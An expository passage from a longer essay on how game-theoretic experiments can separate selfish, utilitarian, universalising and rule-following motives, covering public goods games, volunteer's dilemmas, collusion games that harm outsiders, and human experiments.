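Most people who dislike inequality presumably also care about their own payoff. Suppose A dislikes being behind and, when she is ahead, subtracts b times the gap from her payoff. When row has the extra points, she gives as row if b is above 1/4. When column has them, she gives as column only if b is above 4/7. Between these values, she looks utilitarian in the first matrix and selfish in the second. Whenever b is above 1/4, she stops giving as row when the points move to column. A utilitarian would do that only if she thought those 10 points made a further point worth less than a third as much to the column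 player as to herself, which is hard to believe if the points are worth a few cents each.

The longer version of the SVO Slider Measure addresses the same problem with nine additional items. Each offers a range of allocations that includes an equal split, but the total is largest at one end of the range. A utilitarian chooses that end, while someone who wants equality chooses the equal split.

A person can also combine inequality aversion with universalisation, because Salonia's conditions don't specify how she values outcomes. She can choose the plan whose outcome, including its inequality, she would like best if everyone adopted it. Suppose A subtracts b times the gap between the two players' payoffs from her own payoff, whether she is ahead or behind. In the original giving game, the utilitarian plan is then worth 2 − 8b to her and always giving is worth 1.5 − b. If b is between 1/14 and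 3/2, she gives in both roles, as the unconditional rule requires. If the row player starts with 10 extra points, however, A keeps when she is the column player, while a follower of the unconditional rule still gives.

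## Games with many players

In a group, one action usually affects everyone at once, so A cannot reward the cooperators while punishing the defectors. If two of her partners cooperate and one defects, the reciprocity rule does not determine her action unless it also specifies how many partners must cooperate for her to do the same. The selfish, utilitarian and unconditional objectives need no such change. The totals below include everyone in the group and nobody outside it.

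### The linear public goods game

Each of n players has 1 point and can keep it or pay it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all n players, including those who kept their point. Paying therefore costs a player 1 point and returns r/n to each player, herself included, whatever the others do. A selfish player pays if r > n. A utilitarian pays if r > 1, because the payment changes the group's total by r − 1. A player who follows the unconditional rule always pays.

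With four players, three values of r give the following choices.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 2 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in A's payoff if she pays | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Change in the group's total | −0.2 | +1 | +4 |
| Selfish | Keep | Keep | Pay |
| Joint welfare | Keep | Pay | Pay |
| Unconditional rule | Pay | Pay | Pay |

Two columns are enough to separate the three objectives: r = 0.8, where the game is a many-player Deadlock, and r = 2, where it is a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The third column, r = 5, is a check, because a player who keeps her point there has either misunderstood the game or wants to finish ahead of the others. A player who keeps her point always ends up 1 point ahead of one who contributes.

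Researchers usually define the game so that only the middle column qualifies. In *Angels and devils on our shoulders*, Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025) count a game as a public goods game only if 1 < r < n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar condition from Molander, who defines a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma as one where the total payoff rises with every additional cooperator. For two players, Molander's condition gives the middle region described earlier. An experiment that keeps to these definitions can identify selfish players, but it can't separate utilitarians from followers of the unconditional rule, because both will contribute every time.

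A universaliser compares r, her payoff if everyone pays, with 1, her payoff if nobody does, so she agrees with the utilitarian at every value of r. Partial versions of the two also agree with each other. In the many-player version of *homo moralis*, A imagines that each other player independently copies her with probability k. She pays if r(1 + (n − 1)k) > n. An altruist who gives each other player's payoff a weight of k pays under the same condition.

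Alger and Weibull find the same tie in a game where players choose how much to give. Each player's payoff is the square root of the group's total contributions minus the square of her own contribution. If everyone has the same weight, altruists and universalisers give the same amount in equilibrium. With sixteen players, each gives about 0.16 if all are selfish, and 1 if all are full utilitarians or all are full universalisers.

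This tie depends on what the other players give. If A knows that the other fifteen will give nothing, a utilitarian A gives about 2.5, because the first contributions are worth the most, but a universaliser A still gives 1. An experimenter can therefore separate the two by fixing the others' contributions, which would not work in the linear game.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which every player receives a benefit b if at least one of them volunteers. Each volunteer loses c, which is less than b. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the game to bystanders who could stop to rescue an injured person.

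A's volunteering makes a difference only if nobody else volunteers. If each of the others volunteers with probability p, the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. A selfish player is indifferent when b times this chance equals c, which gives the symmetric equilibrium

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

A utilitarian counts the benefit to all n players, so she is indifferent when nb times the chance equals c, and

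p = 1 − (c/(nb))^(1/(n−1)).

A universaliser chooses the probability p that would give her the highest expected payoff if everyone used it. She maximises b(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) − cp, and setting the derivative to zero gives the same formula as for a utilitarian.

With n = 4, b = 10 and c = 2, the results are as follows.

| | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody does | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
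| Selfish players | 0.42 | 12% | 32 |
| Universalisers, or utilitarians who cannot coordinate | 0.63 | 2% | 34.2 |
| Followers of the unconditional rule | 1 | 0% | 32 |
| One volunteer chosen in advance | – | 0% | 38 |

Four players who follow the unconditional rule waste three contributions, losing 6 points, and earn the same total as four selfish players would expect in equilibrium. This is because a selfish player in equilibrium is indifferent between volunteering and not, so she expects the 8 points she would get by volunteering. Diekmann remarked on how little players earn in this equilibrium.

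Universalisers and utilitarians agree in the first Chicken game and the 3, 0, 8, 1 Prisoner's Dilemma because of a general result. Utilitarians all maximise the same total, so among themselves they play a common-payoff game. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study symmetric games of this kind with any number of players. They prove that if no small change made by everyone together would improve a shared strategy, then no player can improve on it alone. The universaliser's best probability is therefore always an equilibrium for utilitarians.

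Players may still do better than such an equilibrium if they can act differently from each other. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, two identical taxis each choose between a group going home and a group going to work. The payoff is 2 if they serve both groups and 1 if they choose the same one. The best shared strategy is for each to toss a coin, which averages 1.5, but taxis that can agree on who goes where get 2. Utilitarians in the volunteer's dilemma also benefit from talking first, since naming one volunteer raises the total from 34.2 to 38.

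To identify a player's objective, the experimenter has to control what she believes about the others. Let z be A's estimate of the probability that none of the other three will volunteer. A selfish player volunteers if z is above c/b = 0.2, and a utilitarian if z is above c/(nb) = 0.05. Suppose A learns that one in ten earlier trios produced no volunteer, and that her partners will be a trio drawn at random from all the earlier ones. Then z is 0.1, so a utilitarian volunteers and a selfish player does not. If A instead learns that someone has already volunteered, only a player who follows the unconditional rule is certain to volunteer. A universaliser who sticks to her formula still volunteers 63% of the time, although her contribution now benefits no one.

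### Threshold goods

*Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a game in which a good is produced only if at least k players volunteer, and volunteers bear their costs even if there are too few of them. Suppose ten people can each pay 4, and everyone receives 10 if at least six pay. If six people have already paid, a payment by another player, A, lowers the total payoff by 4 and helps nobody. A therefore keeps her money if she is a utilitarian, but pays if she follows an unconditional rule to contribute.

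If A does not know how many others will pay, the utilitarian has to estimate the chance that her payment is pivotal, meaning that exactly five of the other nine pay. A pivotal payment produces 100 for the group and 10 for A. The utilitarian therefore pays if the chance is above 4/100, and the selfish player if it is above 4/10. If each of the others pays independently with probability q, the chance is

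126 q⁵(1 − q)⁴,

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five people from nine. At q = 0.5 it is about 0.25, so the utilitarian pays and the selfish player does not. In fact it never exceeds 0.26 at any q, so the selfish player will not pay unless she has better information about the others.

| Objective | Exactly five others have paid | Six others have paid | Each of the others pays with probability 0.5 |
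|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Pay | Keep | Keep |
| Joint welfare | Pay | Keep | Pay |
| Unconditional rule | Pay | Pay | Pay |

The last two columns separate all three objectives, but the first separates none, because a player who knows she is pivotal gains 6 for herself by paying.

The utilitarian pays when q is between about 0.25 and 0.83. Below that range the project will probably fail with or without her, and above it the project will probably succeed without her. She therefore keeps her money at q = 0.1, pays at 0.5 and keeps it at 0.9. Someone who simply contributes more when she expects others to would not show this pattern, so asking A at all three values is a good way to tell the two apart.

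A universaliser who randomises pays with probability 0.83, the upper end of the utilitarian's range. But if nobody pays, a small increase in everyone's probability of paying costs money and almost never produces six contributors. So paying nothing is also a local optimum, and Emmons and colleagues' theorem implies that it is an equilibrium. Ten utilitarians who each expect the others to keep their money will keep their own and look selfish, as two pessimistic utilitarians do in the Stag Hunt.

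The total payoff can also peak before everyone cooperates, even without a sharp threshold. In the tragedy of the commons, herdsmen share a pasture that a few cattle can graze without harm but too many would ruin. The encyclopedia treats keeping one's cow off the pasture as cooperation and points out that an unused pasture is surely not ideal. A utilitarian herdsman grazes his cow if few others do, while one whose rule is to stay off the pasture does so even when it is empty.

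A surplus contribution is good evidence that A is not a utilitarian, but it doesn't show that she follows the unconditional rule, because she may think it unfair to leave the cost to others. The encyclopedia's example is a person who refuses vaccination and relies on everyone else's to prevent an epidemic. Others may call him a free rider even if one more vaccination would add no protection. If the experimenter had already repaid the six contributors, a player motivated by fairness would presumably not contribute, but a follower of the unconditional rule still would.

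### How group size affects the test

In the linear game with r = 2, each unit A pays returns 0.5 to her in a group of four and 0.02 in a group of a hundred, while the group's total return is 2 in both cases. A selfish player therefore loses more by paying as the group grows, but the utilitarian's reason to pay does not change. A partial utilitarian becomes slightly less willing to pay, because she needs to give every other player's payoff a weight above 1/3 in the group of four and above 0.49 in the group of a hundred.

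This changes if the experimenter increases r along with n. If each payment returns 0.5 to every player, a partial utilitarian in a group of a hundred pays if her weight is above 1/99. The game can then detect very weak concern for others, but it no longer distinguishes weak concern from strong. An experimenter who compares groups of different sizes has to say whether r or r/n stayed the same.

The economist Mancur Olson, in a 1965 passage quoted in *Let George Do It*, argued that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a shared good. Isaac et al., in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran public goods experiments with groups of 4 to 100 people and found that larger groups did not necessarily do worse. This result is hard to explain if everyone is selfish, but is expected if people have some concern for the total payoff.

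One player's effect also becomes harder to see. In the group of a hundred, A's payment raises each person's payoff by 0.02, and rounding payoffs to whole points would usually hide this from everyone. A utilitarian who ignores effects that nobody can notice will then keep her point and look selfish. The encyclopedia describes the same problem with a lake, where one more can of rubbish makes no perceptible difference to the water. But small effects help the experimenter in a repeated game, because the others can't easily tell whether A paid, so she has less reason to pay merely to keep them cooperating.

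One player can still have a large effect in a game with many players. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Philip Pettit drew attention to "foul-dealing", in which one defector leaves the others worse off than if everyone had defected. For example, if every state but one disarms, the armed state may be able to subjugate the rest, however many there are.

Group size has a different effect in the volunteer's dilemma. With b = 10 and c = 2 again, the two formulas give these equilibria.

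| Players | Selfish: each volunteers | Selfish: nobody does | Utilitarian: each volunteers | Utilitarian: nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 90% | 1% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% | 63% | 2% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 35% | 1% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% | 6% | 0.2% |

In large groups, almost nobody volunteers, whether the players are selfish or utilitarian, so individual choices do little to distinguish the two. The group's failure rate distinguishes them better, since as the group grows it rises towards 20% among selfish players and falls towards zero among utilitarians.

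In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith found that people volunteer less often in larger groups, as both formulas predict. However, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments typically do not find the increase in failures that the selfish equilibrium predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play once in groups of 3 to about 100. Volunteering did not consistently rise or fall with group size, which fits neither formula.

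Even a low failure rate in large groups would not show that people are utilitarians. Suppose 5% of people always volunteer, everyone else is selfish, and all of them know this. In a group of a hundred, the selfish players never volunteer, because the chance that nobody else will is under 1%. The overall volunteering rate is 5% and the group fails about 0.6% of the time, which is very close to the figures in the utilitarian row. The experimenter could tell the two populations apart by announcing that someone has already volunteered, since only the people who always volunteer would still do so.

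### Players who choose between principles

So far, each player has had one fixed, sometimes mixed, objective. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann instead model players who choose a principle and an action together. In their public goods game, A can judge her action either selfishly or as a universaliser.

If she universalises, paying is worth r to her and keeping is worth 1, so she pays. If she is selfish, keeping is always better. Her choice therefore comes down to universalising and paying, worth r, or being selfish and keeping, worth 1 plus her share of what the others put in. If each of the others pays with probability p, that share is expected to be r(n − 1)p/n. In the symmetric equilibrium the two options are equally good, which gives

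p = n(r − 1)/((n − 1)r).

With four players, p is 0.44 at r = 1.5, 0.67 at r = 2 and 0.89 at r = 3. Contributions rise with r, but more and more slowly, and Gouri Suresh and Studtmann cite experimental evidence of the same pattern. The model produces this pattern without an adjustable weight on morality.

If r is fixed, the formula predicts that people contribute less often in larger groups, though never less than (r − 1)/r of the time. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann describe the evidence on group size as mixed. The results may conflict partly because experimenters held different quantities fixed. If r/n stays at 0.5, the same formula predicts that contributions rise with group size, from 67% with four players to 89% with ten and 99% with a hundred. But one experiment Gouri Suresh and Studtmann cite found that, at high returns, larger groups contributed less even when r/n was fixed, which the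 formula can't explain.

A more serious difficulty is that the model compares payoffs across principles, so its results depend on the scale used for each one. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann show this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players choose between selfishness and utilitarianism. If the utilitarian principle counts the average payoff, players cooperate a third of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. If it counts the total, they always cooperate, although both versions rank the outcomes identically. The public goods game is just as sensitive, since doubling the value of universalising when n = 4 and r = 2 makes everyone contribute every time. They suggest measuring every principle per person, which is a reasonable convention, but nothing in a player's choices requires it.

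The model also explains mixed results in a different way. Suppose two thirds of the players pay when n = 4 and r = 2. Two thirds of them may be utilitarians and the rest selfish, or they may all be alike and each pay two times in three. A single round can't distinguish these cases. If the experimenter repeats the game with new partners and does not reveal the results, people with fixed objectives should make the same choice each time, while people who choose between principles should vary theirs.

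Repeating the game within one group is less informative, because the model also has asymmetric equilibria. With three players and r = 2, two can settle into paying and one into keeping, and none of them gains by switching. An observer would probably classify two players as moral and one as selfish, even though all three have the same principles available and value them in the same way.

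## Collusion games, where two players' cooperation harms a third party

The totals so far have covered only the players. But two players' cooperation often affects others who have no move in the game, and may harm them more than it benefits the pair. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, gives examples of cooperation that societies forbid, such as students sharing answers in an exam, reviewers asking authors to pay for a favourable review, firms coordinating their prices, and policymakers soliciting personal payments.

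In collusion games, a joint-welfare maximiser has to decide whose welfare to count. A pair-welfare maximiser adds up only the two players' payoffs, while a full-welfare maximiser also includes everyone else the players' choices affect. Both are utilitarians of a kind, but they can make opposite choices.

### A duopoly and its customers

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each makes either 3 or 4 units. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If both make 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. If both make 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If only one makes 4, the price is 5, so that firm earns 20 and the other earns 15. Making 3 units is the cooperative action, because it keeps the price up for both firms. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 18, S = 15, T = 20 and P = 16.

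The customers' gain is the consumer surplus, which is the most they would have paid for the units they buy minus what they pay. Willingness to pay falls from almost 12 for the keenest customer to the market price for the last one, so the surplus is a triangle whose base and height both equal total output, and its area is half the square of total output.

| | Price | Pair total | Consumer surplus | Full total |
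|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both make 3 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| One makes 3, the other 4 | 5 | 35 | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| Both make 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |

The pair-welfare maximiser makes 3 units whatever the other firm does, because making 4 would cut the firms' joint profit from 36 to 35 if the other firm makes 3, and from 35 to 32 if it makes 4. The full-welfare maximiser always makes 4, because each extra unit raises the combined welfare of firms and customers. By colluding, the firms gain 4 and their customers lose 14. The net loss is 10, because some customers go without units that would have cost nothing to make.

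In one-shot play, a selfish firm and a full-welfare maximiser both make 4 units, so defection no longer indicates selfishness. Cooperation shows concern for the partner but not for people in general. Dixit and Nalebuff argue in *Prisoners’ Dilemma* that collusion between real companies generally costs consumers more than it adds to profits, so a company that cheats on a cartel for its own gain often helps the rest of society.

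### Separating the selfish firm from the full-welfare maximiser

Repeating the game separates the two. Let d be the discount factor, the value of a point next round relative to a point now. (The probability of another round, used in earlier sections, has the same effect.) If the other firm plays GRIM, a selfish firm gets 18 in every round by colluding, or 20 once and 16 ever after by competing. It colludes if

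18/(1 − d) ≥ 20 + 16d/(1 − d),

which holds once d reaches 1/2. For the full-welfare maximiser, colluding produces a total of 54 in every round, while competing produces 59.5 in the first round and 64 afterwards. She therefore competes at any d. GRIM's punishment does not deter her, because it makes the other firm raise its output too, which is what she wants.

The experimenter has to tell A that the other firm plays GRIM, because competing in every round is also an equilibrium, and a selfish firm that expected its rival to do so would compete too. The other firm must also be able to see A's output. Dixit and Nalebuff observe that companies cooperate more on prices than on things like repair warranties, where cheating is harder to detect. Repetition supports both harmful and useful cooperation. Macmillan's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, from an economics textbook, describes small fishing communities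 that limit their catches and small cartels that survive despite the temptation to cheat. Pricing algorithms may also collude without explicit communication, according to work cited in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

The experimenter can also remove the customers, keeping the two players' payoffs at 18, 15, 20 and 16 in a game where nobody buys anything. Total welfare is then just the two players' combined payoff, so the full-welfare maximiser cooperates, while the selfish player still defects.

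| Objective | Duopoly, played once | Duopoly, repeated against GRIM (d > 1/2) | Same payoffs without customers, played once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Pair welfare | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Full welfare | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Each of these games isolates a different objective, so any two of them identify all three.

If A can make any amount, a single choice is enough to tell the three motives apart. Suppose the other firm makes 4 units. A selfish firm also makes 4, which maximises its own profit. A pair-welfare maximiser makes only 2, which brings total output to 6 and the pair total to its maximum of 36. A full-welfare maximiser makes 8, which drives the price to zero and raises the full total to 72, although neither firm earns anything.

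### How much harm reverses the choice

The same reasoning applies to any two-player game with two actions. Suppose each player who cooperates costs outsiders h. A's cooperation then raises the full total only if it raises the pair total by more than h. In a symmetric game, the full-welfare maximiser therefore cooperates with a cooperator if

h < 2R − T − S,

and with a defector if

h < T + S − 2P.

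In the 3, 0, 4, 1 matrix, both limits are 2, so the full-welfare maximiser always cooperates if h is below 2 and always defects if h is above 2.

Dixit and Nalebuff give an example in which Coca-Cola and Pepsi each earn $10 million a month if both charge a high price and $9 million if both charge a low one. If only one charges a low price, it earns $12 million and the other earns $7 million. Both limits are then $1 million. Colluding gains the two companies $2 million a month in total. If each company causes half of the consumers' loss, h is above both limits when that loss exceeds $2 million, so a full-welfare maximiser competes exactly when collusion costs consumers more than it gains the firms.

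The two limits differ if the benefit of cooperating depends on what the other player does. The duopoly's profits give limits of 1 and 3. The harm to customers also varies. When a firm makes 3 units instead of 4, customers lose 6.5 if the other firm makes 3 and 7.5 if it makes 4. Both losses are well above the limits, so the full-welfare maximiser competes whatever the other firm does.

If the harm were instead a constant 1.5, the act utilitarian would defect on a cooperator but cooperate with a defector. A rule utilitarian choosing between the two pure actions would cooperate with both. She compares 2R − 2h with 2P, so she cooperates when the harm h is below R − P. This limit is 2 here and always lies halfway between the act utilitarian's two limits. A moderate harm to outsiders can therefore separate act from rule utilitarians even when the other player's choice is known.

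In an asymmetric game, each role has its own limit. Suppose a contractor can pay an official 3, and she can award him a contract worth 5 to him. Awarding it lowers her payoff by 1, through effort and risk, and the public's by 10. Each would rather receive the other's favour without returning it, so bribery is a Prisoner's Dilemma for both. The award raises the pair total by 4 but lowers the full total by 6. A full-welfare maximiser in the official's role would refuse to award the contract whenever the public's loss was above 4.

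The payment only moves 3 from one person to the other and changes neither total. If both move at once, a contractor who maximises the full total has no reason to pay or to refuse. If he moves first and his payment makes the award more likely, he should refuse. The official's choice after she has taken the money is more informative to an experimenter than the contractor's. A pair-welfare maximiser makes the award. If the two will never meet again, a selfish official and a full-welfare maximiser both keep the money and do nothing. An observer might therefore approve of the result without knowing whether the official is selfish or maximising full welfare.

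In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath similarly argues that competition in general is healthy when its benefits to outsiders outweigh the competitors' losses. Runners who train are defecting on one another, because if all of them train equally, the most talented still wins and everyone has worked harder. But spectators gain from the better races. Taking performance-enhancing drugs is also defection, but it seriously damages the athletes' health, so their losses can outweigh the spectators' gains.

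Society may want to prevent players from escaping a Prisoner's Dilemma when their cooperation would harm others. Sunstein (2016), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, credits the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit with this underappreciated point. Many social norms help people cooperate when self-interest would lead them to defect, but antitrust law is designed to keep firms in the dilemma.

### Loyalty and not harming outsiders

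A rule follower's choice in a collusion game depends on whom her rule protects. A loyalty rule requires A to do what she has agreed with the other player, so if the firms have agreed to make 3 units each, she makes 3. A no-harm rule forbids any action that leaves outsiders worse off than her other action would, so she makes 4. The unconditional rule and the rule against defecting on a cooperator cover only how A treats the other player, so both also require her to make 3 if he keeps to the agreement.

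Heath quotes an example of a loyalty norm from the film *Chariots of Fire*, in which British university runners have an unspoken understanding that nobody should train very hard. When an outsider does, the others pressure him to stop. Their norm spares them effort but deprives spectators of faster races.

The no-harm rule has to be limited to outsiders, because competing also harms someone. If the other firm makes 3 units, A lowers that firm's profit from 18 to 15 by making 4 units instead of 3. A rule against harming anyone would forbid both of her actions. Heath holds that competition partly exempts rivals from the norms that govern other relationships. Pendergraft (2022), in *Game Theory*, summarises the resulting principle as a duty to avoid anything that tends to produce a market failure. This duty forbids fixing prices but allows a firm to take a rival's customers by charging less.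 *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) objects that Heath's approach fails to rule out significant harms even under perfect competition. If so, his principle and the no-harm rule are different rules that happen to agree in the duopoly.

The universalisation rule can support either action, depending on the group it covers. If A asks which action would serve her best if both firms took it, she compares 18 with 16 and colludes. Customers have no output to choose, so she can include them only by choosing a plan for every role before roles are drawn at random, as in the asymmetric games. The best plan is then the one with the largest full total, so she competes. The rule's definition also specifies a group in other settings. In *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), for example, the group is all consumers.

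Telling the two rules apart is easy, since they disagree in the duopoly. But loyalty leads to the same choice there as pair welfare, and the no-harm rule leads to the same choice as both selfishness and full welfare. Three games with new partners separate all five objectives, provided that the players promise each other to cooperate before they learn the payoffs:

- The 3, 0, 4, 1 Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, in which each cooperator costs an outsider 1.
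- The same game with a harm of 3 per cooperator, repeated against a partner who plays GRIM, with d = 1/2.
- The Deadlock with payoffs 2, 0, 5, 4, played once, with no outsiders.

| Objective | Small harm, played once | Large harm, repeated | Deadlock, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Pair welfare | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Full welfare | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
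| Loyalty rule | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| No-harm rule | Defect | Defect | Either |

All three games are necessary. Only the small-harm game separates full welfare from the no-harm rule, because a full-welfare maximiser accepts a loss of 1 to an outsider for a gain of 2 to the pair. Only the repeated game reliably separates the no-harm rule from selfishness, because a selfish player gains by harming an outsider only in that game. Only Deadlock separates loyalty from pair welfare, because A lowers the pair's total there by keeping her promise. Two of the eight possible sets of answers fit none of the objectives, which gives the experimenter a modest check for careless answers.

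An experimenter can measure how much a player cares about outsiders by repeating the one-shot game with increasing harm to the outsider. With the 3, 0, 4, 1 payoffs, a player who follows the no-harm rule stops cooperating as soon as there is any harm, a full-welfare maximiser stops when the harm reaches 2, and a loyal player never stops. But a player who gives her partner's payoff a weight of 2/3 and the outsider's a weight of 1/2 also stops at 2. Her cooperation gives her partner 3 and loses her 1, so it is worth 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1 to her before she counts the harm, and she counts a harm of 2 as 1. The experimenter could work out both weights by adding a second series in which the partner gains more from her cooperation.

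### Who belongs in the full total

Whoever writes down a payoff matrix must first decide whose payoffs to include, so the matrix can't be used to settle who counts as affected. Economists face the same problem when they add up the costs and benefits of a policy, and they call it the question of standing. *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (Whittington and MacRae, 1986) argues that the field has paid too little attention to this question. The difficult cases it discusses include foreigners, criminals, future generations and nonhuman entities.

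The choice of whose welfare to count can reverse what a full-welfare maximiser does. If all the duopoly's customers live abroad and only residents count, the full total equals the pair total, so she colludes. In the bribery game, her choice can also depend on whether gains from crime count. If they don't, the award has no benefit to offset the public's loss, so she refuses to make it however small that loss is, as someone who follows the no-harm rule would.

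One reply is that cost-benefit analysis should count effects on everyone, "to whomsoever they accrue". Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, quotes this guidance but says practice is more complex, and asks whether foreigners' preferences and criminal activity should count. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, looks for answers in the method's own value assumptions. On this view, accepting the method means accepting some limits on who can be left out. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, separate the questions of which jurisdiction the analysis covers, which people within it have standing, and which of their preferences count.

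These replies make the choice less arbitrary, but each relies on a value judgement that the payoffs don't supply. Whittington and MacRae conclude that problems of standing can't always be resolved and that analysts should treat them more explicitly. As with the choice of units, an experimenter can define both totals in advance and see which one fits A's choices.

The exact weight on outsiders often matters less than whether they count at all. Suppose A, in the duopoly, counts each point of consumer surplus as w points of profit. If the other firm makes 3 units, she competes when 6.5w is more than 1, and if it makes 4, she competes when 7.5w is more than 3. She therefore competes in both cases whenever w is above 0.4, and colludes in both only if w is below about 0.15.

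In the game without customers, the utilitarian choice also depends on whose welfare counts. The experimenter pays out 36 if both players cooperate and 32 if both defect, so the players' extra 4 comes from the experimenter's budget. If A counts the experimenter's money as well as the players', no choice changes the total, so a full-welfare maximiser has no reason to cooperate.

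## Experiments with human players

The tests described so far assume that the experimenter knows what a player expects, that the player makes no mistakes, and that the player responds to the payoffs rather than the names of the actions. With real people, any of these assumptions can fail. A selfish person may cooperate because she expects a reward, a utilitarian may tick the wrong box, and either may react to the word "cooperate". Experimenters deal with these problems in different ways, and their conclusions about motives depend on how well they do so.

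### Raising the total or equalising payoffs

An experimenter can make beliefs about what others will do irrelevant by letting only one person choose. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. Seven of the games were two-player dictator games. The table shows six of these, with the payoff to A, the chooser, first in each pair.

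| If A does not help | If A helps | Change in total | Share who helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 400, 750 | +350 | 69% |
| 400, 400 | 375, 750 | +325 | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| 600, 300 | 500, 700 | +300 | 33% |
| 700, 200 | 600, 600 | +300 | 73% |
| 800, 0 | 400, 400 | 0 | 22% |

In the seventh game, player A could take 200 and leave the other player 800, or reduce both payoffs to zero. None of the 36 people who played A chose zero.

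The selfish and utilitarian choices differ in the second, third and fourth rows, which cover four games. Players made the utilitarian choice in 67 of these games' 138 decisions, just under half. But many of the people who helped were probably not utilitarians. In both the third and fourth rows, A can give up 100 so that the other player gains 400. Anyone who consistently gives the other player's payoff more than 1/4 as much weight as their own should help in both. But 33% helped when doing so would leave them with less than the other player, and 73% helped when it would make the payoffs equal. The first group played in Barcelona and the second in Berkeley, but results were almost the same in the game played in both cities, so location probably doesn't explain the gap of 40 percentage points.

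Charness and Rabin conclude that people want to raise the total but care most about whoever has least. They call these "social-welfare preferences", and find them consistent with 97% of the 232 choices in the seven games, compared with 75% for inequality aversion and 68% for selfishness. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the model lets each person's weights vary widely. It rules out an option in only two of the games, the free gift in the first row and the destruction of money, and in both A can raise the total without giving anything up. The evidence against inequality aversion is stronger, because that model is right in only 49 of the 106 cases where it makes a definite prediction. Charness and Rabin also cite studies, including work by Engelmann and Strobel, that question whether people lower others' payoffs to reduce inequality.

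Other games in the study test reciprocity by having the other player move first. A again chose between 400 each and 375 for herself with 750 for him. When he had given up between 725 and 800 for himself, which would have left A with nothing, 38% or 39% of choosers helped him. When he had turned down 550 each, only 7% helped in Barcelona and 18% in Berkeley. A utilitarian would help in every case, since the rejected option no longer affects the total. So a large share of the people who will pay to raise the total stop doing so when their partner has acted selfishly.

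These comparisons are between groups, so they show that the share of helpers changed but not which people would have changed their answers. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) likewise distinguish tests that compare different samples from tests that follow the same people through several games. Identifying one person's objective requires the second kind of test.

### One dilemma and six explanations

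Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, had 96 students in Zürich play a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 30, S = 5, T = 50 and P = 10. Each student chose an action as first mover and a response to each first move, and estimated how often others would cooperate in response to each move. The experimenters then drew the roles at random and paid the students for both their choices and the accuracy of their estimates.

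| Response to a cooperator, to a defector | Students | Cooperated as first mover | Expected cooperation after cooperating, after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 9 | 7 | 61%, 19% |
| Cooperate, defect | 36 | 33 | 67%, 12% |
| Defect, cooperate | 6 | 1 | 27%, 39% |
| Defect, defect | 45 | 13 | 35%, 21% |

Most students responded as the selfish player or the reciprocity rule would. Only seven made all three of a utilitarian's choices, and they may have been following the unconditional rule instead. Both lead to the same choices throughout this game because T + S = 55 lies between 2P and 2R.

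The first moves reveal much less. When moving second, 47% of students cooperated with a cooperator and 16% with a defector. A selfish first mover who knew this would expect to earn 16.7 from cooperating and 16.3 from defecting, so she would cooperate. Students who reciprocated also expected far more cooperation in return for their own than students who always defected did. Miettinen and colleagues model each stated belief as a weighted sum, with weights of 0.53 on the true rate, 0.27 on the student's own response and 0.19 on a term for optimism. An experimenter who assumed that everyone had accurate beliefs would therefore mistake some differences in expectations for differences in motive.

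The researchers then counted how many students' choices fitted each of six utility functions, given the students' stated beliefs. They assigned the same parameters to students who made the same three choices, picking the values that fitted as many of those students as possible. A flexible function fits more choices because it rules out fewer, so they also scored each function by the share of actual observations it fits minus the share of possible observations it allows, which gives zero for a function that allows everything. Finally, they estimated a statistical model with random error and compared the results using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. For the last two columns, they grouped students only by their responses as second mover.

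| Utility function | Students it fits | Score (higher is better) | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism (constant weight on the other) | 44% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Inequality aversion | 60% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare (more weight when ahead) | 82% | 0.26 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 83% | 0.26 | 218 |
| *Homo moralis* | 83% | 0.33 | 289 |

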